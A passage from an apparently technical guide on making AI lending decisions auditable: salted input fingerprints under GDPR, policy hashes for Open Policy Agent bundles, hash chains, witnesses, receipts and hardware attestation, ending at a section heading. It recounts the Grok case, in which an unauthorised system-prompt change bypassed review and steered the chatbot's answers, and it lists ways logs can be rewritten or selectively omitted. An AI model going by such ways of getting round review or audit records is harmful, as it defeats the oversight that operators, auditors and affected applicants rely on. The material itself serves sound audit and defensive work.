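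The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has since gone further. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat even a keyed or salted hash of personal data as personal data. They say that a hash without a key or salt is generally not enough to protect confidentiality on a public blockchain, a shared database that anyone can read. The guidelines apply to a lender's private log only by analogy, but the reasoning about guessing is the same.

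The guidelines are less clear on whether an operator should put such hashes on a blockchain at all. According to one passage, a keyed hash or similar proof is preferable if storage there is necessary, but another advises against recording personal data in hashed form because it is hard to erase. A lender should therefore be cautious about publishing its input fingerprints, even if it salts them.

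Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The draft is open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft's reasoning, a salted fingerprint is personal data for the lender, which has the input and the salt, and for a company that stores the log on the lender's behalf. An independent researcher who receives the log without the salts might be able to treat the fingerprints as anonymous, but a contract that forbids her to identify applicants would not be enough by itself to make them anonymous. She would also have to consider the log's other fields, since the time of a refusal could identify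 an applicant to someone who knows the time of the application.

### After the lender erases the input

The EDPB says organisations must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. Suppose the lender erases the application, bank statements and bureau file in September but keeps the decision record, the part digests and the salts. In October, the auditor can't recover the documents from their digests, so she can't read the model's input or rerun the model on it.

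The auditor can still check a copy somebody else kept. If the applicant still has the PDF of the bank statements she uploaded, the auditor can hash it with the salt and compare the result with the part digest from March. A match shows that the lender logged that exact file. A fresh download from the bank might not match, even with the same transactions, because the new PDF may contain a different creation date. The auditor can check the bureau file only if the bureau kept a copy.

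If the lender destroys the salts too, the auditor can't check even the applicant's PDF. The salts are destroyed to prevent such checks. According to the EDPB, nobody should then be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the salt has not leaked and the hash function is still secure. The lender can leave the fingerprint in the log, so the signature on the record stays valid. If the fingerprint were an unsalted digest of guessable data, the lender would have to remove it, and the signature would no longer match.

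*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a log for AI agents that stores hashes of sensitive values instead of the values themselves, so that an operator can disclose the values later without keeping personal data in bulk. The system is still under construction. Somebody must still have kept the values for later disclosure to work, so the lender has to set a deletion date that leaves time for complaints. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation refuse erasure while it needs the data for a legal claim, but that exception would help only if the lender still had the input when the applicant complained.

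## Computing the policy hash

The applicant scored 71 in March, and the lender refused the loan under its policy. If the policy's limit had been 75, the same model and bank statements would have led to approval. An auditor therefore needs the rules in force on 12 March, and the policy hash has to cover all of them.

### What counts as policy

Several different things go by the name of policy, and some are easier to hash than others.

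| Kind of policy | Example at the lender | What to hash | What else affects the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds for the model's output | Decline any application that scores above 65 | The rule file and the table of limits | The program that evaluates the rules |
| Access rules for an agent, a model that acts through other software | The model may open a credit-bureau file but may not send a refusal letter | The rule file and the list of permissions | The state of the account at that moment |
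| System prompt | "Count overtime as income only if it appears in six consecutive months" | The text as the model receives it | The model that reads it |
| Content filter | Block any explanation that mentions the applicant's health | A word list, or the files and cut-off of a classifier | The software that runs the filter |

Operators often keep thresholds outside the model so they can change them without retraining. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that gives probabilities for YES, NO and TBD, where TBD sends the case to a person or another fallback. Each answer has its own threshold. The system returns the most probable answer if at least one answer reaches its threshold, and TBD otherwise. The audit record stores the policy version with the probabilities.

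The verdict depends on the code that applies the thresholds as well as on their values. Suppose the model gives YES 0.50, NO 0.40 and TBD 0.10, and the thresholds are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.50 respectively. NO reaches its threshold, so the formula as written returns the most probable answer, YES, even though YES is below its own threshold. A programmer could reasonably write a stricter rule that requires the most probable answer to reach its own threshold, and that rule would return TBD. The lender should therefore hash the code together with the thresholds.

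Access rules can also contain exact numbers. *ClinGuard* checks each action that a clinical agent proposes, then approves it, returns it for revision, vetoes it or refers it to staff. One of its example rules treats a patient as unstable if mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. A file can hold the whole rule. But if the evidence is in free text, a separate component has to extract it and estimate how reliable the result is. If that component is a language model, the policy hash should cover its fingerprint too.

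A system prompt is easy to hash because it is text, but its effect depends on the model. Two models may apply the same overtime instruction differently, whereas a rule engine applies "above 65" the same way every time. The auditor therefore also needs the model fingerprint to identify how the lender applied the instruction.

Content filters range from word lists to classifiers, which are models with their own weights, tokenizer and cut-off. The lender can fingerprint a classifier like any other model, then record the fingerprint and the cut-off in a manifest of policy files. The policy hash is the digest of that manifest. If an outside company runs the filter, the lender may be able to record only a vendor identifier.

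### Bundles in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates rules for other software. The lender's application could send it a score and receive "approve" or "decline". Solozobov treats OPA's decision log as the existing format closest to his own schema and notes that organisations already use it at production scale. The log has no fields for the model, so the lender has to record the model fingerprint elsewhere.

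Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains how an operator packs rules and data into a compressed archive, the bundle. The lender's bundle might contain four files:

```
.manifest             the revision and other settings
.signatures.json      a signed list of file hashes
lending/rules.rego    the rules
limits/data.json      {"max_score": 65}
```

The rules are in Rego, OPA's own language:

```
package lending

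default decision := "approve"

decision := "decline" if input.score > data.limits.max_score
```

OPA returns "approve" unless the score is above the limit, which it reads from the data file.

A bundle's revision is an optional string that OPA copies into its decision log. The operator can choose any string, and one of OPA's examples uses a Git commit hash, which identifies a saved state of the source code. The commit doesn't necessarily identify the bundle, because somebody might build the bundle from a file with uncommitted changes.

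A digest of the bundle's contents makes a better revision. Writing the digest into the bundle's manifest changes that manifest, so the lender can leave the revision field empty, hash a manifest of the files as it does for the model, and then fill in the result. The auditor empties the field and repeats the calculation. Hashing the compressed archive is less reliable because archives usually store file dates, so packing the same files twice can produce different bytes.

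The signature file lists the path and hash of every other file. If the operator has turned on verification, OPA handles a new bundle in these steps:

1. It checks the signature with a public key that the operator supplied separately.
2. It checks that the signed list names exactly the files in the bundle.
3. It hashes each file and compares the result with the list.
4. It activates the bundle if every check succeeds. Otherwise, it keeps the old bundle and reports an error.

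The signature also covers the manifest, so it ties the revision to the rules. But the lender could sign two different bundles with the same revision, which is another reason to use a digest. OPA accepts MD5 and SHA-1 for the file hashes, so the lender has to choose SHA-256 or another secure hash function.

The auditor can't reliably infer which bundle was active from the time of a decision. OPA loads updates while it runs, and in one sample configuration each copy checks for them every 10 to 20 seconds, so two of the lender's servers could briefly apply different rules. A server that rejects an update keeps using the old rules, whatever the registry lists as current. The revision in the decision record should therefore come from the copy of OPA that made the decision.

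### Recovering the rules from the decision log

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the fields of each log entry. These matter most to the auditor:

| Field | What it gives her | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| `revision`, for each bundle | The bundle in use during the evaluation | The bundle itself, unless the lender kept it |
| `path` | The rule that the application asked for, here `lending/decision` | The rule's text, which is in the bundle |
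| `input` | The data that OPA received, such as the score of 71 | Values that the lender removed for privacy |
| `result` | The verdict | Values that the lender removed for privacy |
| `version`, among the labels | The release of OPA | The options with which the lender started it |
| `nd_builtin_cache` | Results of calls that might give another answer next time | The whole field, if the entry is too large |

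None of the fields contains a hash of the bundle. The auditor looks up the revision in the lender's archive, recomputes the bundle's digest, checks its signature and reads the rule at the logged path. If the bundle contains a limit of 65 and the input is 71, the rule gives the logged refusal.

Some rules fetch data while they run. Suppose the lender also declines anyone with two missed payments, and the rule gets the number from the credit bureau using `http.send`, a function that contacts another server. In March the bureau reports two missed payments, but by October it has corrected the file to show none. Running the rule again with a live request could then produce an approval.

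The `nd_builtin_cache` field records each such call with its arguments and result, so the auditor can supply the March reply instead. The field shows what OPA received, but not whether the bureau's report was true. When an entry exceeds the upload size limit, OPA drops this field and sends the rest. Long bureau files are most likely to cause this, so the lender should keep its own copy of every reply.

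OPA can also erase or replace sensitive values before it uploads an entry, and it lists the places where it did so. If a rule used a removed value, the auditor has to get that value from another record. Some decisions may have no entry, because operators can write rules that drop certain entries, and OPA discards entries above a configured rate. The rules for removing and dropping data are also policy, so if the lender keeps them in the bundle, the auditor can read them to see which data the lender chose not to log.

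### Hashing the rules that run

The evaluator must run the same bytes that the logging software hashed. Suppose OPA loads the rules at 09:00, an employee saves a new version to disk at 10:30, and the logging software hashes the file on disk at 10:42. The record then contains the hash of the new rules, although the old rules produced the refusal.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2, Beshane's prototype, avoids the problem because its evaluator runs on the hashed bytes, but it handles only one fixed pattern-matching policy. The lender's rules also use a table of limits, so the lender's software would have to load and hash the table in the same way and then use only the in-memory copies of the rules and table.

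A bundle can include a version of the rules compiled to WebAssembly, a compact format that people can't easily read. Open Policy Agent (OPA) runs this version for any query that the manifest assigns to it, so an auditor who opens `rules.rego` may be reading text that OPA never evaluated. A digest of the bundle covers both versions but doesn't establish that they match. To check that, the auditor can compile the source with the same OPA release and settings and compare the result with the module in the bundle.

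The lender should likewise hash a system prompt as the model receives it, not a copy in a repository.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

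If xAI's account is complete, the weights were the same before and after 3:15, so a hash of the model files would not have revealed the change. A hash of the running prompt in each log entry would have changed with the first altered answer, and comparing it with a registry of reviewed prompts could have raised an alarm within minutes.

The digest would not have identified the person responsible or stopped the change. To stop it, the serving software would have to refuse any prompt that isn't in the registry. The people who edit prompts should not control that registry, because someone who gets around a review might otherwise register the new digest too.

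xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI again blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company traced the fault to an update in an "upstream code path", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

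In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's July posts was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. An auditor who hashed the public copy in July would therefore have computed the hash of a different prompt from the one in use. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

### One policy hash, two verdicts

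Even if OPA runs exactly the hashed rule file, the verdict may depend on something outside it. If the lender hashes only `rules.rego` and raises the limit in the separate table from 65 to 75 on 1 June, the hash stays the same.

| | 12 March | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the table | 65 | 75 |
| Digest of `rules.rego` alone | 3c91…a7e0 | 3c91…a7e0 |
| Digest of the whole bundle | e05a…93f4 | 7d22…b15c |
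| Verdict on a score of 71 | Decline | Approve |

In October, the auditor receives the rule file, finds that its digest matches the log, and runs it with the current table. The result is an approval. The auditor might conclude that the lender broke its own rules, even though the limit in force in March required a refusal. Leaving the table out of the digest could also hide real misconduct, such as an employee lowering the limit to 60 for one afternoon. A digest of the whole bundle would have revealed both changes.

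That digest is out of date as soon as the lender changes the data without sending a new full bundle. OPA allows this through delta bundles, which patch data but not rules and can't be signed. To reconstruct the limit, the auditor needs the original bundle and every later patch in order, so the lender should compute a new policy hash after each patch.

Delta bundles can also fail without changing the rule file. A patch with an empty list of changes deletes all the data. The lender's rule would then have no limit to compare with the score, and OPA would return the default, "approve", for every applicant. OPA also doesn't save delta bundles to disk, so a server that restarts while it can't reach the source of updates could load a saved bundle with an older limit.

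Data can also enter OPA from outside any bundle. The `roots` field in the manifest lists the parts of OPA's rules and data that the bundle controls. If the field is missing, the bundle controls all of them. If it lists only `lending`, the auditor knows that the limit came from outside that bundle.

The time at which a rule runs can also change the verdict. A rule might reject payslips more than 90 days old. A payslip from 20 February passes on 12 March but fails in October, so the auditor has to run the rule with the March date.

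Feature flags, which switch parts of a system on or off, have a similar effect on prompts. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese repost of xAI's template for Grok 3, shows a line about web search that is included unless `disable_search` is on, and a passage about memory that is included only if `enable_memory` is on. The two flags can produce four different prompts from one template, and the template's digest is the same for all four. The lender should log the flags or hash the assembled prompt.

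A newer evaluator may also interpret the same file differently. OPA has two versions of Rego's syntax, and if the manifest doesn't name one, a startup option can determine which applies. A file that loads under one version may fail under the other. Staff would probably notice that failure, but they might miss a new release that corrected a date function and moved a few applicants across a cut-off. The lender should put the syntax version in the manifest and log the OPA release.

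To handle changing data, *ClinGuard* makes each verdict depend only on versioned rules and a frozen, time-stamped snapshot of the context. It hashes the snapshot before the agent proposes an action, so nobody can later substitute information the system didn't have. Faramesh, an agent control system surveyed by Solozobov, also records a hash of the system's state beside the policy version.

The lender can apply the same idea by deciding in advance which code covers each item. The lender chooses the limits, flags and syntax version, so they belong in the policy hash. The bureau's reply and the date used for the payslip are facts about one decision, so they belong in the input fingerprint.

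### A new hash with the same verdicts

Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in `rules.rego` changes the policy hash, even though every applicant would get the same verdict as before. For its signatures, OPA hashes the exact bytes of rule files, but it parses JSON and YAML data files and sorts their fields before hashing them. Adding spaces to the table of limits therefore doesn't change its hash in the signature.

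The lender could strip comments before hashing, but then the hash would no longer cover the exact text that OPA loaded. OPA also acts on specially formatted comments, called annotations, which can set the entry point for a build or add rule identifiers to the decision log. Comments in a system prompt are riskier still, because a note staff meant for each other can influence the model if it remains in the assembled text.

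It is simpler to accept the new hash and keep both versions. The auditor can compare them line by line, and because the lender's rule is short, she will easily see that only the comment changed. For a long set of rules, the lender can also run several thousand past applications through both versions. If all the verdicts match, the change is probably harmless, though an unusual application outside the test could still get a different verdict.

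### Preserving the policy text

Nobody can recover the rules from a hash. If the lender deletes the March bundle, the auditor can't tell from the hash e05a…93f4 whether the limit was 65 or 60, or whether the policy had a limit at all. A log format that requires only a policy hash doesn't ensure that anyone has kept the policy.

The auditor can recover a missing value if she has the rest of the text. If only the limit is missing, she can try every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one reproduces the hash. She can't recover an entire lost rule file by guessing. An outsider with the rest of the rules could find the limit the same way, so a policy hash that the lender publishes needs a secret salt, just as an input fingerprint does.

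The lender should preserve each bundle with its later patches, the prompt templates and flags, any classifier used as a filter, and the release of OPA that evaluated the rules. It can't rely on the copy OPA saves for restarts, because that copy contains only the most recently activated bundle. The rules and tables usually take a few kilobytes, so the lender can easily store every version. They rarely contain personal data, so the lender can normally keep them for as long as it keeps the decision records that refer to them. A classifier needs far more space, but without its files the auditor can't find out why the filter blocked a particular explanation.

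## Tying the three codes to one decision

The lender can now compute all three codes, but its software still has to put the right ones in each decision's record. A record can contain three correctly computed codes and still be wrong if another model was running or the score belonged to another applicant.

### Who fills in each field

Before relying on a field, the auditor should find out where the logging software got the value. A model fingerprint usually comes from one of three places.

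| Source of the fingerprint | How it can go wrong | What the field records |
|---|---|---|
| A constant in a configuration file | Staff replace the weights and forget to edit the file | The model that staff meant to run |
| A value from the calling program | The program has an outdated value or sends a false one | The model that the caller named |
| A digest that the serving process computes as it loads the weights | Somebody tampers with the process, or changes the weights after loading | The model that the process loaded, if nobody has tampered with it |

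One record can mix these sources. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 ties its policy digest to the rules it runs. Beshane states that it doesn't authenticate the model's identity, the user's identity or the time, which all come from the caller. So the auditor can rely on the policy field more than on the others, even though one signature covers them all. The lender should note in its registry where each field comes from.

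Speed is a weak reason to use a constant. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a model during its download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate hashing pass afterward added up to 53%.

The same care applies to evidence produced later. *CATP* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents do on a local machine, issues signed receipts after each decision. The software copies the policy digest in each receipt from the log entry it wrote at the time of the decision. It never recomputes the digest from the current policy file, which may have changed since.

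### Model swaps and gradual rollouts

A cached fingerprint can become wrong when the model changes. Suppose a server hashes its model at 09:00 and caches the resulting fingerprint. If an engineer loads new weights at 10:30 and the cache isn't updated, the applicant's 10:42 record will identify the old model. Spoczynski and Melara add that attackers may target the cache itself.

Restarts can cause a similar fault. In KServe, an open-source platform for serving models, a helper program downloads the weights before the server starts. If only the server restarts, the helper doesn't run again, so a check in the helper would miss any changes made to the files since the download. Kliukovkin recommends recording the result of any check under the files' digest rather than their address, because the same address can later lead to different files.

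To avoid stale values, the serving process can keep the weights and their digest together in memory and always replace both at once. Each request then uses the same pair from start to finish, so a request that began before a swap finishes on the old weights and logs the old digest.

Large services usually replace a model on a few servers at a time. This can take a while: in Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 40.7 minutes when the server had to download it, against 11.7 seconds when the machine already had the files. Meanwhile, the same application could go to either version. A lender with several servers might have this morning:

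| Time | Event | Model on server 3 | Current model in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | The rollout begins | Old | New |
| 10:42 | Server 3 scores the applicant | Old | New |
| 11:25 | Server 3 loads the new model | New | New |

If the logging software looks up the current model in the registry, the applicant's record will contain the new model's fingerprint. The lender can produce files that match that fingerprint, and the signature will be valid, but the auditor will be examining a model that did not process the application.

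Some decisions need several model calls, for example one to summarise the bank statements and another to give the score. During a rollout, these calls could reach different versions. The lender should log a fingerprint for each call, or send all calls for one application to the same server.

Policies roll out separately from models, so a server could briefly combine a new model with an old limit. A registry that lists models and policies separately would show both as approved, even if nobody had tested them together. It is better to list the permitted combinations, with dates.

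### Building the signed record

The lender can build the record for one application as follows:

1. The website gives the application a request number, say 5118, as soon as it arrives.
2. The software that assembles the prompt hashes the exact bytes it sends to the model and passes on the input fingerprint with the request number.
3. The serving process returns the model's output together with the request number and the model fingerprint.
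4. Open Policy Agent applies the limit and returns the verdict with its policy hash.
5. The logging software checks that all the request numbers agree, hashes the model's full output, and adds the time.
6. It puts the fields into canonical form and signs them together.

The request number has to stay with the data at every step. If the logging software matched inputs to outputs by order of arrival, one delayed reply could swap two applicants' scores. The number also prevents somebody from reusing an old signed approval for a new application with the same data.

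One signature over all the fields stops anyone from combining the model fingerprint from one record with the output from another. The lender logs the score openly, so it needs the output digest only for longer text, such as the model's explanation. If that text is short enough to guess, the digest needs a salt, as the input fingerprint does.

AIREP, the experimental protocol for evidence about single decisions, specifies the exact bytes to hash and sign. The software leaves out the record's own hash and signature, puts the rest into canonical form and adds a label such as `AIREP/0.2/hash/decision` in front. It hashes the result, then signs the digest together with a second label and the name of the signature algorithm. Abak explains that a verifier must take the algorithm from its own settings, because the hash doesn't cover the record's algorithm field.

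### Chains, batches and witnesses

Signatures don't reveal that somebody has deleted an entire record. A hash chain can, because each record includes the hash of the one before it. Racioppi writes the rule as *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two. With shortened hashes, part of the lender's chain might look like this:

```
Record 5117        Record 5118        Record 5119
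previous: 90ab     previous: 2c4e     previous: d713
score:    58       score:    71       score:    44
hash:     2c4e     hash:     d713     hash:     66f0
```

If an employee deletes record 5118, record 5119 contains a hash, d713, that matches no remaining record. But if the employee deletes 5118 and every later record, the shorter chain has no broken link. The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype that filters what an AI assistant sees during screen sharing, accepts such a shortened chain and even an empty one.

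The lender itself holds the signing key, so it can remove a day's records, recompute every later hash and sign everything again. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source tool that writes hash chains for AI agents, gives this as the reason a chain kept by the operator isn't enough.

The lender can also group its records into batches and build a Merkle tree over each batch, as it might for the tensors of a model. In RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a batch covers consecutive records under a single policy. The program signs a statement containing the root, the number of records, the first and last record numbers, the policy and the hash of the previous batch's statement. To show that one record belongs to a batch of 100,000, the lender gives the auditor about 17 digests, or 544 bytes, and she doesn't have to read anybody else's record. In Beshane's tests, building and signing a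 batch of that size took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record against it took about 4 microseconds.

The statement includes the number of records because two different lists of records can have the same root. When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, the program pairs the last one with itself. Three records A, B and C therefore give the same root as four records A, B, C and C, and only the signed count distinguishes them.

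Since the lender signs the batches, it could also replace them. To detect this, an independent witness regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. For example, if the witness stores "5,240 records, latest hash 8e02" at 11:00 on 12 March, the lender must produce a chain in October whose 5,240th record has that hash. Changing any earlier record would change that hash.

The lender could still rewrite the 10:42 decision before 11:00. Racioppi acknowledges the same gap in Mandato, his proposed log for AI agents, and suggests more frequent checkpoints or a second signer. A timestamping service can help in a similar way by signing the latest root together with the time. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that such a signature shows the records existed by then, but not exactly when the events happened.

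| What somebody does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| An employee without the signing key changes a score | The record's signature |
| The same employee deletes one record from the middle | The hash chain |
| The same employee deletes the latest records | A later batch statement or witnessed hash that the auditor gets from elsewhere |
| The lender rewrites an old record and signs everything again | A hash that the witness stored before the change |
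| The lender shows different chains to the auditor and the regulator | A comparison of the latest hashes in the two chains |
| The lender never logs the decision | None of these |

Abak warns that a witness could also be dishonest and sign two conflicting hashes for the same chain, so auditors may need to compare the hashes they received or use several witnesses.

### Decisions that never reached the log

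If the lender sent one application in a hundred to a server with logging turned off, its chain would still be unbroken and the witness would detect nothing, because the chain covers only the records that the software wrote. Request numbers help if the website assigns them on arrival, since a missing record then leaves a gap in the sequence. They don't help if the logging software assigns them as it writes, because an unlogged request never gets a number.

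Another check is to log each request before the system evaluates it and its outcome afterwards. VeritasChain Standards Organization's *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026), a press release for software that documents refusals by AI systems, describes a rule that the number of attempts must equal the total number of completed outputs, refusals and errors. With 1,000 attempts, 940 outputs, 50 refusals and 8 errors, two outcomes are missing. The rule can't detect a request if the software logged neither the attempt nor the outcome.

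To detect missing or invented entries, the auditor needs a record that the lender's AI system doesn't write, such as the credit bureau's bill for searches or a printing company's list of refusal letters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing the two records in both directions. A refusal letter with no decision record points to a missing entry, and a recorded refusal with no letter may be invented.

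Zhao gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the firm in March. The mail server recorded one such email that has no approval in the complete approval log, which contradicts the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to know that she had seen every such email and match each one to an approval. If part of the approval log is lost and she finds no email that was sent without approval, the claim stays undecided. The lender's claim to have logged every decision is likewise hard to support but easy to contradict.

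Brömme expresses coverage as a ratio, *C* = *M*/*N*, where *N* is the number of events that should be in the log and *M* is the number that are. If the bureau billed the lender for 1,240 searches and the auditor finds records for 1,238 of them, *C* is 99.8%. *N* has to come from outside the log, because otherwise a missing record would lower both numbers and leave the ratio at 100%. Even the bureau's bill omits any application that the lender decided without a search.

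The lender can make missing entries less likely by sending every request through one logging program and setting the model server to refuse all other connections. Racioppi proposes this arrangement for the tools that AI agents use, though he has not yet published measurements. The arrangement protects better against a programmer's carelessness than against tampering by the lender, which controls both programs.

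Receipts are a stronger protection. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns a signed receipt for each decision, containing the record's number and a digest of its contents. If the lender sends the receipt with the refusal letter, the applicant has evidence outside the lender's control. In October she can demand the matching record, and the lender can't credibly claim that the record never existed.

A log operator can also omit records when answering an auditor's query. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes an operator that returns ten matching records when there are twenty, and each of the ten passes every cryptographic check. The auditor can guard against this by downloading the full log and searching it herself, or by querying several independent logs that should hold the same records.

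### When a record reaches the disk

A power cut can erase a record even if nobody acts dishonestly. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the lender's software releases a decision before its record reaches the disk and the server then loses power, the applicant may receive a refusal that has no record.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 lets the operator choose when to release the decision. In buffered mode, the program hands the record to the operating system and returns a receipt marked as not durable. In the two synchronised modes, it first waits until the operating system reports that the data is on the disk. Beshane measured the cost on one Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

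| Mode | Median time | Time within which 99% finished | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.9 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Buffered record | 141.9 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Synchronised, full | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Forcing each record to disk made the median wait more than 100 times as long. Extra threads didn't help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads, it still handled only about 243 requests a second, and the median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds.

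The tests used a single pattern-matching policy, with no language model and no network, so they don't predict the speed of a complete service. They suggest that the safer setting is fast enough for the lender. About 242 records a second is nearly 21 million a day, and a language model will usually take much longer than 16 milliseconds to read several months of bank statements. The safer setting might be too slow for a filter that checks every message on a large chat service.

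If a write fails, the program stops instead of skipping to the next number. After a restart, it discards an incomplete final record but won't open a log that has a damaged complete record or a gap in the numbers. It can't detect that somebody has restored an older, valid copy of the whole log, so the witness must also check for that. A receipt marked "durable" can be wrong if the disk is faulty, since the disk may report that it has saved data when it hasn't.

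### AIREP's record types and assurance classes

The lender's record ends with "Decline", but what happens next affects the applicant. Abak separates four events that logs often record as one.

| AIREP record | Example at the lender | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The system declines application 5118 | Whether the lender instructed anyone to act on it |
| Control | The letter service reports that it received an instruction to send a refusal | Whether it sent the letter |
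| Execution | The letter service reports that it sent the letter | Whether the letter arrived |
| Effect | A courier's tracking page shows the delivery | Whether the refusal was correct |

The Control record contains a digest of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a digest of the action carried out. If the service sent an approval letter by mistake and recorded it accurately, the two digests would differ. Equal digests show that the two records agree, but not that the service sent anything.

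AIREP also assigns each record to one of three assurance classes:

- *Core* means that the record has the right structure and its hash is correct. Anybody can fabricate a whole chain that meets this standard.
- *Authenticated* adds a valid signature under a key that the verifier already accepts for that producer.
- *Witnessed* adds a recent, signed statement from an independent witness about the length and latest hash of the chain.

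A record can drop to a lower class later. If a thief stole the lender's key in August and the lender revoked it, the March record would be only Core in October, even if its signature was genuine. The time in the record doesn't prove it was signed before the theft, because the thief could have written any date.

None of the classes means that a record is true. AIREP's Decision record includes digests of the input and the output, but it doesn't require an exact copy or version of the policy. The lender would have to attach its policy hash as further evidence.

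The protocol is still at an early stage, with a first beta of the current version published on 9 September 2026. An outside developer's verifier gave the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases, and the project attributes the one mismatch to an error in the expected results. Nobody outside the project has yet built both a program that writes the current records and a program that checks them, then tested the two together.

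### From signed weights to a signed output

Sharif's draft, which also defines the record for quantised copies, approaches the problem from the model's side. It links three signed statements, each of which refers to the one before:

1. The *weight signature* covers a digest of the model's weights and a reference to a statement about the training data.
2. The *deployment statement* assigns a new signing key to one running copy of the model. It contains the digest of the weights, the public half of the key and a field for hardware evidence.
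3. The *output signature*, which the running copy makes with that key, covers digests of the prompt, the output and the weights. It also covers the time, a sequence number and a random value that the server uses only once.

To check a decision, an auditor verifies the output signature, finds the deployment statement for the key, and confirms that both contain the same weight digest. She then follows the references back to the weight signature and the training data. If the lender had given its new model a new key during the rollout, she could have used this check to identify which version signed the applicant's score.

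Several details of the draft would cause trouble in practice. It puts the signature and most of the signed values in the reply headers, but has no header for the model version or the deployment's identifier, so a verifier has to get both from somewhere else before checking the signature. It also doesn't specify a canonical form for the signed values.

Some of the rules work better for a customer who checks a reply immediately than for an auditor who checks it months later. The draft recommends rejecting signatures more than 300 seconds old, so the auditor would have to skip that test. It also recommends changing the keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list after another 30 days. By October, the March key would be in the provider's private archive, and the auditor would need an independent copy.

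The signed values identify only the weights, so the lender would have to add its own model fingerprint and policy hash. The larger weakness is that, without hardware evidence, the deployment statement is only the operator's claim that the key belongs to a server running those weights. A server running other weights could sign with the same key.

Sharif's individual draft expired on 2 October 2026, and no newer version was available in the first days after that. Sharif has renewed a companion draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), until 19 February 2027, but it defines a hash-chained log format for AI agents and doesn't replace the expired draft. The nearest current alternative is *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual draft, valid until 6 January 2027. In an AIR receipt, one signature covers the model's identity and the hashes of the input and output. AIR is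 designed for models that run inside protected hardware, and a verifier still has to check the hardware's own report before relying on the receipt.

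## Showing that the fingerprinted model was running

A signed decision record can contain the fingerprint of a model that never ran, because the lender's own software fills it in. The lender can offer the auditor stronger evidence in two ways. One is attestation, in which a chip signs a report about the software it loaded. The other is a proof of inference, a mathematical proof that the auditor can check without trusting the lender's hardware.

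### How attestation works

Some recent processors can run software in a protected environment, whose memory is closed to all other software on the machine, including the host's operating system. Intel's TDX does this for a whole virtual machine, and some NVIDIA GPUs can join the environment, which makes it fast enough for large models. If the lender had used such a server, its software could have produced the evidence like this:

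1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory, which here contains the operating system and the serving program. The result is the *launch measurement*.
2. The serving program reads the model's files into protected memory, hashes them as they arrive and computes the model fingerprint.
3. The program generates a pair of signing keys. The private key never leaves the environment.
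4. An outside party, such as the witness that stores the log's latest hash, sends a nonce, a random number for a single use. The program hashes the fingerprint, the public key and the nonce together, then puts the result into a field of the hardware's report that is reserved for the software's own data.
5. The hardware signs the report, which contains the launch measurement and the data field.
6. The program signs each decision with its private key.

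In October, the auditor checks the report's signature against the chip maker's certificates. She compares the launch measurement with the one she expects, recomputes the data field, and uses the public key to check the signature on the applicant's record. She also needs evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a signed statement from the GPU in the data that the processor's report covers.

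The nonce stops the lender from presenting an old report after it has changed the server. The auditor couldn't have sent the nonce herself, because nobody had asked for an audit in March. Chantasantitam and colleagues allow for this by separating the party that requests a report from the verifier who checks it later. The lender should keep the report, the nonce and the chip maker's certificates from that day, and the witness should keep its own copy of the nonce with the time.

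### Why the weight digest depends on the code

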